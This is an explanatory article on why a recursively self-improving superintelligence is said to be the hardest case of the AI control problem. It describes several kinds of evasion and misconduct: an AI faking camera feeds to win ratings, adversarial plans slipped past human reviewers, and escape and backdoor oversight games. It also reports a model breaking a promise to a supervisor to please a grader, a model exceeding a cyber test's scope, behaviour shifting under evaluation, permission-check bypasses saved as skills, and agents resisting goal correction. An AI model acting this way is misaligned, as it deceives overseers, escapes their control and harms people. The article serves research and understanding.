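# Recursively self-improving superintelligence as the hardest case of the AI control problem

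## What is the AI control problem, and which case is said to be the hardest?

The AI control problem is the question of how people can remain safely in control of an AI more capable than they are while still benefiting from it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defined it roughly this way in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), after collecting nearly forty earlier definitions. He ranked a self-improving superintelligence as the hardest case. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and this one also keeps improving itself. He ranked narrow AI, AI at about human level, and a superintelligence that does not improve itself as easier to control. He therefore inferred that whoever can solve the hardest case can also handle the easier ones.

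### What counts as control

The definition requires both control and benefit. A computer that nobody switches on is perfectly controlled but useless. A machine that runs an economy very well but takes no instructions may benefit everyone without being under anyone's control.

Yampolskiy also requires a solution to come close to guaranteeing safety, because he counts partial safety as no safety at all when human existence could be lost. He expects the public to reject a machine that makes mistakes as often as an average person doing the same task, or even less often. One of the definitions he collected covers every advanced AI in the world, on the grounds that a single escaped system would be enough to pose a threat. He simplifies his own analysis by considering only one system.

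In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the control problem as a new version of the principal–agent problem, in which one party tries to get another, with interests of its own, to act on its behalf. *Superintelligence 13*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, summarises his two versions. A sponsor who pays for an AI project has the familiar problem of getting employees to do what the sponsor wants, and the developers then have the same problem with the AI. Bostrom does not think the developers can rely on watching how the AI behaves, which leaves him with two families of methods, capability control and motivation selection.

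Capability control is an attempt to make an AI safe by limiting what it can do. The developers can box the system, keeping its contact with the outside world to a minimum, although it needs some contact to be useful. They can arrange its surroundings so that it has an incentive to cooperate. They can stunt it by limiting its faculties or information, if they can find a level that is both safe and useful. They can also set tripwires, secretly testing the system and switching it off if it fails a test. A test might include a "honey pot", a temptation meant to get a dangerous system to reveal itself.

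Motivation selection means trying to make an AI safe by shaping what it wants to do. Its makers might write its goals in directly, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. They might choose goals so modest that the AI has little reason to interfere with most of the world. They might specify a procedure for the AI to work out what people value. Or they might start from a mind whose motives are already decent, such as an emulated human brain, and make it smarter.

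John Danaher, summarising the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, stresses Bostrom's point that either family of methods has to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may hold a decisive advantage over the people trying to apply them. Yampolskiy, who calls motivation selection "motivational control", reports general agreement that capability control can at best provide extra time. He adds that the AI's makers probably have to build in the right motives during design, since they are unlikely to manage it after deployment.

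Alignment is a different thing again. It is the property of an AI that its goals and behavior are what its makers intend. Motivation selection is the work the makers do; alignment is what they have if the work succeeds. One formal definition that Yampolskiy reproduces, by a writer named Worley, shows how alignment and control come apart. Take a human, an AI and a set of choices. Let h(x) be the value that the human puts on choice x, and a(x) the value that the AI puts on it. The AI is aligned with the human over that set if, for every pair of choices x and y,

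h(x) ≤ h(y) implies a(x) ≤ a(y).

The formula requires the AI to like y at least as much as x whenever the human does. It doesn't specify who makes the decisions, so an AI could satisfy it perfectly while making every decision itself. Worley's plainer version also requires the human to know enough about the AI to believe it shares the human's values, but this still gives the human no power to overrule the AI. Yampolskiy therefore treats value alignment as an approach to the control problem, the one researchers currently study most, rather than as the problem itself.

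Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when a passenger orders, "Please stop the car!"

Under *explicit* control the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. The software takes the words almost literally, and Yampolskiy puts assistants such as Siri in this category. Under *implicit* control the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road. The software has some common sense but still tries to carry out the command. Under *aligned* control the software uses a model of the passenger, concludes that the order probably means the passenger needs a restroom, and drives on to the first rest stop. Under *delegated* control the system needs no order. It stops the car at a gym because it has judged that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

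Across the four arrangements, from the stop on the highway to the trip to the gym, the passenger's words count for less and the machine's judgment about the passenger counts for more. The passenger who gets an instant stop has full command but may die as a result. The passenger taken to the gym may be better off than any order would have made them, but has no say, and Yampolskiy states that the AI is in control. He does not recommend plain obedience either, because orders contradict one another, human language is ambiguous, and a machine can follow the letter of an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, a failure called perverse instantiation. Some people have proposed a fifth arrangement, which merges human and machine into one cyborg. Yampolskiy expects the human brain, which does not improve as the machine does, to become a bottleneck and eventually stop taking part in decisions.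 The tension between command and safety later becomes part of his case that full control is impossible.

### The ladder of cases

Yampolskiy thinks much of the confusion about the control problem comes from failing to distinguish between the very different machines that people might want to control. He divides them into four kinds.

Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, is at the bottom. Yampolskiy's example is a static program that plays tic-tac-toe. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions. A patient person or a short checking script can go through the source code and establish what the program will do in every one. He calls such a program fully controllable, explainable and safe. A narrow program that keeps learning after its release is a harder subcase, because its behavior may change after someone has checked it.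 He also distinguishes deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way, from nondeterministic ones, and considers control of the deterministic kind much easier and solvable in theory.

The next case is artificial general intelligence, which performs at about human level across many kinds of task. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives the example of a human-equivalent AI that runs a city's traffic system. Unlike with tic-tac-toe, nobody can list every situation that will arise, so the makers cannot tell the system in advance what to do in each. They have to trust it to extend their intentions to cases they never considered. The stakes are large but limited to the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians.

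The next level up is superintelligence. One example is the "oracle" of the control literature, a system that answers questions from inside an isolated computer and has no other way to act. Suppose its answers are far better than any human expert's, but its code never changes. Its overseers can't match its intelligence, but they are at least dealing with the same system every day.

The hardest case is said to be a superintelligence that recursively improves itself. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The successor is the next version of the AI, whether the AI rewrites its own code or trains a new system from scratch. A generation is one round of this process, from a version to its successor. The standard example is the seed AI, which *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines as an AI designed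 to understand, modify and recursively improve itself.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes recursively self-improving software from programs that change themselves in more limited ways. Some programs only modify themselves. A computer virus, for example, may scramble its own code to avoid detection while doing exactly what it did before. Other programs improve, but only within a fixed method. Genetic algorithms, for instance, breed and select candidate solutions to tune a program's settings, and returns diminish after the early gains. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing program run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes it would stop improving.

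Recursive self-improvement requires that a system also improve its ability to improve itself. It can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one, and each version should be better than the original at producing the next. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn the same distinction. He calls it weak self-improvement when the intelligence making the improvements stays essentially the same, as human brains did while the culture they produced grew at an accelerating pace. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve that intelligence.

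When Yampolskiy wrote in 2015, recursive self-improvement was purely theoretical, and he knew of no working software that did it. But he also described a mixed form, which he called indirect, where human scientists and AI programs build better AI together. That form is now ordinary practice. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 its AI model Claude generated more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebases. People still reviewed the code, and this review had become the new bottleneck.

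### From Good's machine to Yampolskiy's paper

The worry is about as old as the field. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that once machines had learned to think, they would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described how this could happen in 1959 and gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

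Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could presumably do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain to them how to keep it under control. Quotations often leave out this condition, including the one in Yampolskiy's 2015 paper. The condition states the control problem, which Good did not try to solve there.

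In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), took a self-improving seed AI as his default scenario and asked what a careful designer should assume about it. He distinguished two meanings of "conservative". Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative in assuming half as many drivers as expected, while the engineer who builds the bridge is conservative in assuming ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer. They should assume that the AI will rewrite its own architecture quickly and without human help, and plan for a first version that makes no unrecoverable error. He preferred to design for the more powerful machine because what made it safe would probably also work for weaker ones, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry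 minivans, while a design meant for weaker machines might fail with a stronger one. He also admitted that a designer can always add assumptions until the problem becomes impossible.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much wider readership in 2014. In his argument, as the critical paper *Don't worry about superintelligence* summarizes it, AI research will predictably produce minds that can improve their own cognitive powers. Repeated improvement should lead to an intelligence explosion and soon to a superintelligence, which could drive humanity extinct and might form the goal of doing so. Bostrom therefore considers it urgent to solve the control problem first.

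In 2020, Yampolskiy asked whether the AI control problem can be solved at all. He observed that researchers were investing in a problem nobody had shown to be solvable, whereas computer scientists normally check that first. To answer the question, he chose to examine the hardest case, recursively self-improving superintelligence. He presented parts of the work at two conferences in 2021. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility* in May 2022 with a new title and light edits. Both versions give the same ranking of cases and the same reasons for starting with the hardest.

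### The argument for starting with the hardest case

Yampolskiy gives those reasons in a single paragraph. He begins by identifying recursively self-improving superintelligence as the "likely worst case variant" of the control problem. Given that identification, the argument has four premises:

1. The worst case sets the resources that a full solution needs.
2. A solution to the worst case would also cover the simpler cases.
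3. As technology advances, people will eventually have to face the worst case.
4. People will get only one chance at the worst case, but may get several at the easier ones.

He concludes that the worst case is the one to analyse, and he leaves the average and easy cases to future work.

Premise 1 borrows worst-case reasoning from other fields. Yampolskiy names computational complexity, cryptography, risk management and adversarial games, where experts design for the least favorable assumptions so that the design also works under better ones. A computer scientist who wants to guarantee an algorithm's running time looks at the input on which it is slowest, because a time limit that holds for that input holds for all the others. A cryptographer assumes a capable and hostile attacker for the same reason. According to Yampolskiy, the worst case gives a lower bound on the resources needed to address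 the problem fully. If checking a tic-tac-toe program takes an afternoon and controlling a self-improving superintelligence takes fifty years of research, then solving the whole control problem will take at least fifty years.

The second premise is the transfer claim, the modern form of Yudkowsky's bridge, which holds that people who could solve the hardest variant could also handle the simpler ones. Yampolskiy infers this directly from ranking this variant as the hardest and offers no separate evidence for it.

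Premise 3 shifts the argument from what is worth analysing to what will happen. If nobody ever built a recursively self-improving superintelligence, the hardest case would be only of theoretical interest. Yampolskiy holds that progress will eventually produce one, but he gives no date.

Premise 4 has the longest history in Yampolskiy's own work. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he wrote with Spellchecker, compares AI failures with computer break-ins. When a narrow AI fails, the damage is about as serious as in ordinary cybersecurity, and people can repair it and learn from it. A single failure of a superintelligent system might cause a catastrophe that leaves no chance of recovery. Cybersecurity therefore tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while the safety of a superintelligence requires that there be none. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks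 a long spoken interview with Yampolskiy into numbered premises, includes the absence of a second chance among them and again draws the contrast with cybersecurity. A remark by Yudkowsky that Yampolskiy quotes in the 2020 paper shows how much this premise matters. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing.

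Yampolskiy writes that solving the easier cases may serve as a proof of concept and help build a toolbox of safety mechanisms. Other researchers would rely much more on the easier cases, through bootstrapping, in which people use each generation of trusted AI to help make the next, stronger generation safe. Yampolskiy also concedes that his worst case may not be the worst possible.

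## Why is a system much smarter than its overseers hard to control?

A system much smarter than its overseers would be hard to control even if it only answered questions and never improved itself. The overseers can't predict its answers or fully check them. If its aims differ from theirs, it will be better at finding gaps in their safeguards than they are at closing them. They also may not survive their first serious mistake.

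### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

A club player who sits down against a chess grandmaster can foresee who will win but not how. The Elo system, which rates players by their results, can put a number on the outcome. If the club player has rating A and the grandmaster has rating B, the club player can expect to take this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a club chess player rated 400 points below a grandmaster has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9 percent, in a game between them. The ratings don't predict the moves. If the club player could foresee the grandmaster's moves, they could play equally good ones themselves, and there would be no rating gap.

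The overseers of a superintelligence are like a club player trying to follow a grandmaster's game. They can't check what the system will do in every situation, as a patient person can with a tic-tac-toe program, but they might know what it is trying to achieve. A spectator who knows that the grandmaster wants to win can trust that a strange-looking move serves that end. Overseers could similarly trust a superintelligence's strange-looking plans if they knew its goal was to help them. On this view, safety depends on knowing the system's aims.

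Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI, call this reasoning "intriguing but fallacious". They illustrate it with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Nobody has to predict AlphaGo's next move to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They agree that overseers don't need to predict every output, since a fully predictable system would be useless to them. But overseers do need to predict whether the system's behavior will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes, and knowing its aims already requires that prediction.

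Their case depends on what a system's "aims" are. If the word only summarizes what the system tends to do, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then nobody can know the aims before knowing the behavior. If the system instead acquires its aims in training, its makers see only how it behaves in training, and that behavior may fit several different aims. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it will paint every floor red once it has access to paint. Engineers would know the aims in advance if they could write them directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a technological fantasy for the kind of AI that companies now build.

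Knowledge of a trained system's aims is no shortcut for its overseers, but those aims may still be easier to discover than its moves. Overseers could study the system's internal workings, or watch it in thousands of varied situations, and learn a good deal about what it pursues without being able to plan as well as it does. How reliable their conclusions are would depend on how good their tests are.

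Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that no method could predict whether a highly intelligent system will act safely. Their argument is informal, unlike the undecidability theorems that other writers apply to the question. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the outcome of its own deliberation before completing it. A safety check would have to be simpler than the superintelligence it checks, so the superintelligence could run the check on itself and learn the outcome before deliberating. That contradicts the assumption, so no such check can exist. The argument depends heavily on certainty, however. Most people can be almost sure, without deliberating, that they won't decide to burn their house down tonight. A similarly confident forecast about a few catastrophic kinds of action would be very useful, although Yampolskiy, who wants something close to a guarantee,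 might still reject it.

### Judging work that one cannot follow

Overseers who can't foresee a system's actions may hope to judge them by their results, as patients do with surgeons. They then risk rewarding whatever looks good to them. Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes an example in which this goes badly wrong, even though nobody builds the AI to deceive.

The AI in the example watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its makers train a model to predict the video the cameras would record if the AI carried out a given sequence of actions. People watch these predicted videos and rate how good each future looks. The makers then train a second model to imitate the ratings. To act, the AI searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating from the second model.

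This can work well as long as the raters understand the world about as well as the predictive model does. If the model comes to understand it much better, some plans will gain influence in ways that the model can follow but that no rater could notice on a video. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fiction. The fiction can leave out the drawbacks of real futures, so it can get a higher rating than any future the AI could bring about. The search then selects a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the video.

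The AI's makers built it to find plans whose videos get high ratings, and it has done exactly that. A better search makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find the fakes. Christiano also gives a more modest version, in which an AI designing a computing cluster corrupts the benchmarks its makers use to measure the cluster's performance.

Giving the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they had missed could also fail, as Christiano describes. The AI's model of the world may also predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. Finding such a model may be too complex a task for anyone to divide into pieces that assistants could do or check. Developers who refused to use the model would fall behind their competitors, while those who used it could not tell whether events off camera were leading up to a fake.

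Christiano thinks a failure like the one with the cameras is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain, and might take a long time to happen. A plausible story of how a training scheme could fail is enough for his research method, which is to reject any such scheme, but a forecast would need much more.

Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior can follow what its grader rewards rather than what its makers want. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, tested this on several models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, the researchers trained two copies of each model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task. The other learned that the leaders valued finishing the task but the grader rewarded honesty. In one test,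 the model had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, and then could finish its task only by editing it. A version of o3 from late in its training broke the promise in 87 percent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers planted these beliefs, so the figures don't measure how often o3 would do this in ordinary use, but they are relevant to Christiano's worry. In normal training the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that cares about the developers' wishes behaves just like one that cares about the score, and overseers who look only at the results can't tell them apart.

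### Bad luck and an adversary

The search in the camera example works against the raters without any hostility. A superintelligence with aims of its own might work against its overseers deliberately, and many disputes about AI risk depend on whether it would. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes a system optimizing against its overseers from a process that merely happens to produce bad systems.

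His example of an adversary is an unaligned AI that proposes actions to a team of ten smart people, who check them for hidden dangers. He expects the AI to find a harmful action that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of all possible actions were disastrous, that wouldn't protect the team, because the AI is looking for those actions.

Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a thousand is catastrophic and that reviewers catch 999 of every thousand catastrophic plans. If the system draws up its plans without regard to the reviewers, the chance that a given plan is catastrophic and also passes review is one in a million. Now suppose the system is searching for a catastrophic plan that will pass review, and can consider a million plans before it submits one. About a thousand of them will be catastrophic, and the reviewers would miss about one of those, so the system submits that one. To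 do this, it has to predict what the reviewers will overlook. The gap in ability may let it do so, and also prevents the reviewers from predicting the system.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model in small steps toward better scores and has no intent to harm anyone. If half of the models it might produce were aligned, the makers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. Likewise, the chance of getting a model that would pass training and then kill its makers depends on how common such models are among those that training might find. The mere possibility of such a model doesn't show that training will produce it.

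Training would determine, more or less by chance, whether the makers of a superintelligence faced an adversary. If they did, Shlegeris thinks that blocking most of its strategies would achieve very little. The harmlessness of most possible actions is therefore not a good reason for calm, because an adversary could choose the harmful ones. The possibility of a deceptive model doesn't make disaster certain either, because nobody knows how often training would produce one.

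### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how an overseer's chances of success depend on the difference in ability between it and the system it oversees. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to prevent something and a "Houdini" tries to get away with it. Each model played both sides against the others and received an Elo rating for each role. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

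| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models have argued for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

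The percentages are estimates the researchers calculated from lines fitted to the ratings. They assume bootstrapping from weaker trusted models to stronger ones. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of every step succeeding. Even so, the Guard usually lost in three of the games. The Debate figure looks better than it is because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time. The rates fall further when the gap exceeds 400 points.

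The games differed in who gained more from being smarter. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, more capable models gained more as saboteurs than as auditors, because they more often wrote flaws that worked at all, not because they hid them better. Even the strongest saboteurs did not do much better than 50 percent against the weakest auditors. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight that favor the overseer when abilities are equal, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the adversary.

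These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. The Houdinis were instructed to misbehave, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. The estimates also extend straight lines beyond the measured range, although in the researchers' own theory those lines eventually flatten. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, and making one of them smarter changes nothing. If some form of oversight had a similar ceiling for the adversary, a superintelligence would be no harder to oversee in that way than a system that had just reached it, but nobody has found such a ceiling in the oversight of real AI systems.

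Real oversight involves more than a single contest. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes it as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI tests showing that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

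### Only one try

Yudkowsky, like Yampolskiy, thinks that people will get only one chance with a superintelligence. He argues that researchers therefore have to train and test systems too weak to be dangerous, and hope that the results still hold for a dangerous one.

Yudkowsky argues that safety methods that work on weaker systems are likely to fail on much more capable ones. Such a system has options that its predecessors never had, so its makers can't have tested how it would use them. Some problems, such as a system behaving well to deceive the people training it, may not appear in weaker systems. If deception appears about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half of the others will first appear when overseers can no longer trust what they see. A careful developer also can't solve this by stopping at a safe level, because less careful ones would carry on. Yudkowsky still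 doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle.

If any failure of oversight is permanent, succeeding on the first try would not be enough. Engels and colleagues calculate that if each round of oversight fails with probability p, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance drops below one half after 69 rounds.

People who expect gradual progress reply that AI will not leap from harmless to deadly in a single step. They expect each new system to be somewhat more capable than the last, with somewhat more serious failures, and developers to learn from each failure. An incident in July 2026 fits this picture quite well. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. It had deliberately left the model's internet access on, as it usually did. According to Anthropic's *An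 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI and Anthropic both investigated the model's behavior and published their findings, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

The reply works only if the small failures come first and resemble the large ones. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky to a sudden jump in ability during training, but this doesn't reassure him much. He thinks a sufficiently capable misaligned model would probably just wait until its makers connected it to the internet, which they want to do anyway to make money. Such a model would produce no small failures to learn from. The benefit of gradual progress therefore depends on AI systems behaving the same way in tests as they do outside them.

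### Behavior under test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that current models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. A model that considers this possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is true or acted on it.

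Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which a model acts on its awareness of being tested. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored whether that awareness had shaped a real choice. It had in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed, which matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test poses a very different problem from one that behaves worse.

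Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

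That may explain an apparently conflicting result in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Given a task that tempted it to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent with an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The line revealed roughly what the test was about, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

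In the July incident, the model's belief that it was being tested seems to have made things worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were only part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

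These results don't look much like the patient deceiver Shlegeris describes, which would behave well in tests and badly afterwards. OpenAI found the opposite pattern. But the results weaken the reply from gradual progress, because developers can learn from a test only if they know how a model's behavior in it relates to its behavior elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of being tested.

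## Why is control harder still when the system builds its own successors?

An AI that builds its own successors is harder to control than one that stays the same, because no safety check on it is final. People have to check each new version again, and a revision may alter the tests and permissions they rely on. A rational AI would have a reason to pass its goals on intact, but it would preserve bad goals as carefully as good ones, and it might not be competent enough to preserve either.

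### What a revision can change

A proof that a program is safe applies only to the code analysed. In his 2015 paper on self-improving software, Yampolskiy points out that every rewrite therefore needs a new proof. He suspects that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than starting from scratch. That would help with small changes, but a recursively self-improving system may replace most of its code from one generation to the next.

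The makers of a self-improving system might try to keep some parts fixed, such as its goals and the module that verifies changes. Yampolskiy compares these parts to stretches of DNA that stay the same across related species, and he leaves open whether such a system needs them. He also expects an AI that becomes smarter and more rational to remove constraints its makers programmed into it, much as a person might try to get rid of a bias.

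How much people have to recheck after a revision depends on what it changed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to run tests before submitting, which changes how it does its tasks. It might change the rule by which it selects examples for its own training, which changes how it learns. Or it might replace the procedure it uses to revise such rules, for instance by searching through several candidate rules instead of adjusting a single one. This third kind of change makes the self-improvement recursive.

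In a slightly simplified form of their notation, h is the agent's way of doing tasks, B is its way of learning, and U is the procedure that revises B. Each round t produces

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

where A is the learning process, E is new experience and F is feedback on earlier attempts. U is on both sides of the second line because the current procedure produces its own replacement. People who have shown that Uₜ never weakens a safety rule have not yet shown anything about Uₜ₊₁, which will shape the generation after that.

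*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a workaround to bypass a permission check. The harm ends with the task if the agent keeps no record of the workaround, but later versions may learn it if the agent saves it as a reusable skill and gets high scores for using it. The problem is worse if the agent changes its procedure for admitting new skills so that it no longer checks for bypasses. Many later updates can then go wrong, and tests designed for the old procedure may not cover what the new one produces.

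Testing a version thoroughly may also reveal little about its descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code and found a mismatch between an agent's score on a coding benchmark and its potential for further self-improvement. This finding concerns ability, but if it also holds for safety, a version could pass every test and still produce unsafe successors.

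### Would an AI protect its own goals?

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals without being told to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, summarize the reasoning that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. A chess program whose goal is to win would not turn itself into one whose goal is to lose, because it would then win fewer games. If Omohundro is right, the makers of a self-improving superintelligence have to get its goals right only in the first version, because the system will then preserve them.

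Everitt and colleagues tested this argument mathematically and found that whether it holds depends on how the AI evaluates its own future. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

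In an example with invented numbers, the agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's, so a perfect reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Honest play earns it 0.6 per step on average, worth 6 in total. If it stopped caring about chess and moved at random, it would earn 0.1 per step, worth 1 in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would assign quite different values to the future after using the bug.

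| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Future moves it expects | Value of honest play | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Does not affect the result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Those of its modified self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent no policy beats rewriting its goal into one that every outcome satisfies, and they warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the change would affect its later moves, so it is indifferent and might wreck itself by accident. Only the realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that every version it turns itself into will keep choosing the best actions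 by the original utility function, even if it can modify itself in any way at any time. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

Goal preservation helps only if the original utility function is right. If its makers got it wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the function to keep changing as the agent learned what people value, the agent will want to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Goal preservation therefore makes it more important to get the first version right, because a misaligned system would defend its goals against correction through every later generation.

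The theorem also assumes an agent that always picks the best action and knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality. They found that if an agent sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, self-modification can make its misalignment grow exponentially, because a mistaken rewrite can produce an agent that makes more mistakes, including in its next rewrite. Other imperfections, such as an inaccurate model of the world, did not get worse over time in their analysis.

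Present AI models would face a further difficulty because they have no separate utility function to copy into a successor. Training spreads whatever aims they have across billions of parameters. A model that wanted its successor to share those aims would first have to find out what they were. Its behavior in training might not be enough to identify them because, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued about human overseers, the same behavior may fit several different aims.

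### Trusting a successor that one cannot simulate

To pass on its goals, an AI has to judge whether a proposed successor would keep them. If the successor were no smarter than itself, the AI could do this by working out everything the successor would do. It could not do this for a smarter successor, just as a club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's every move.

Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a technical report on it, introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They treat it as one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion serves human interests. The initial AI has to reason reliably about later versions of itself because people may be unable to.

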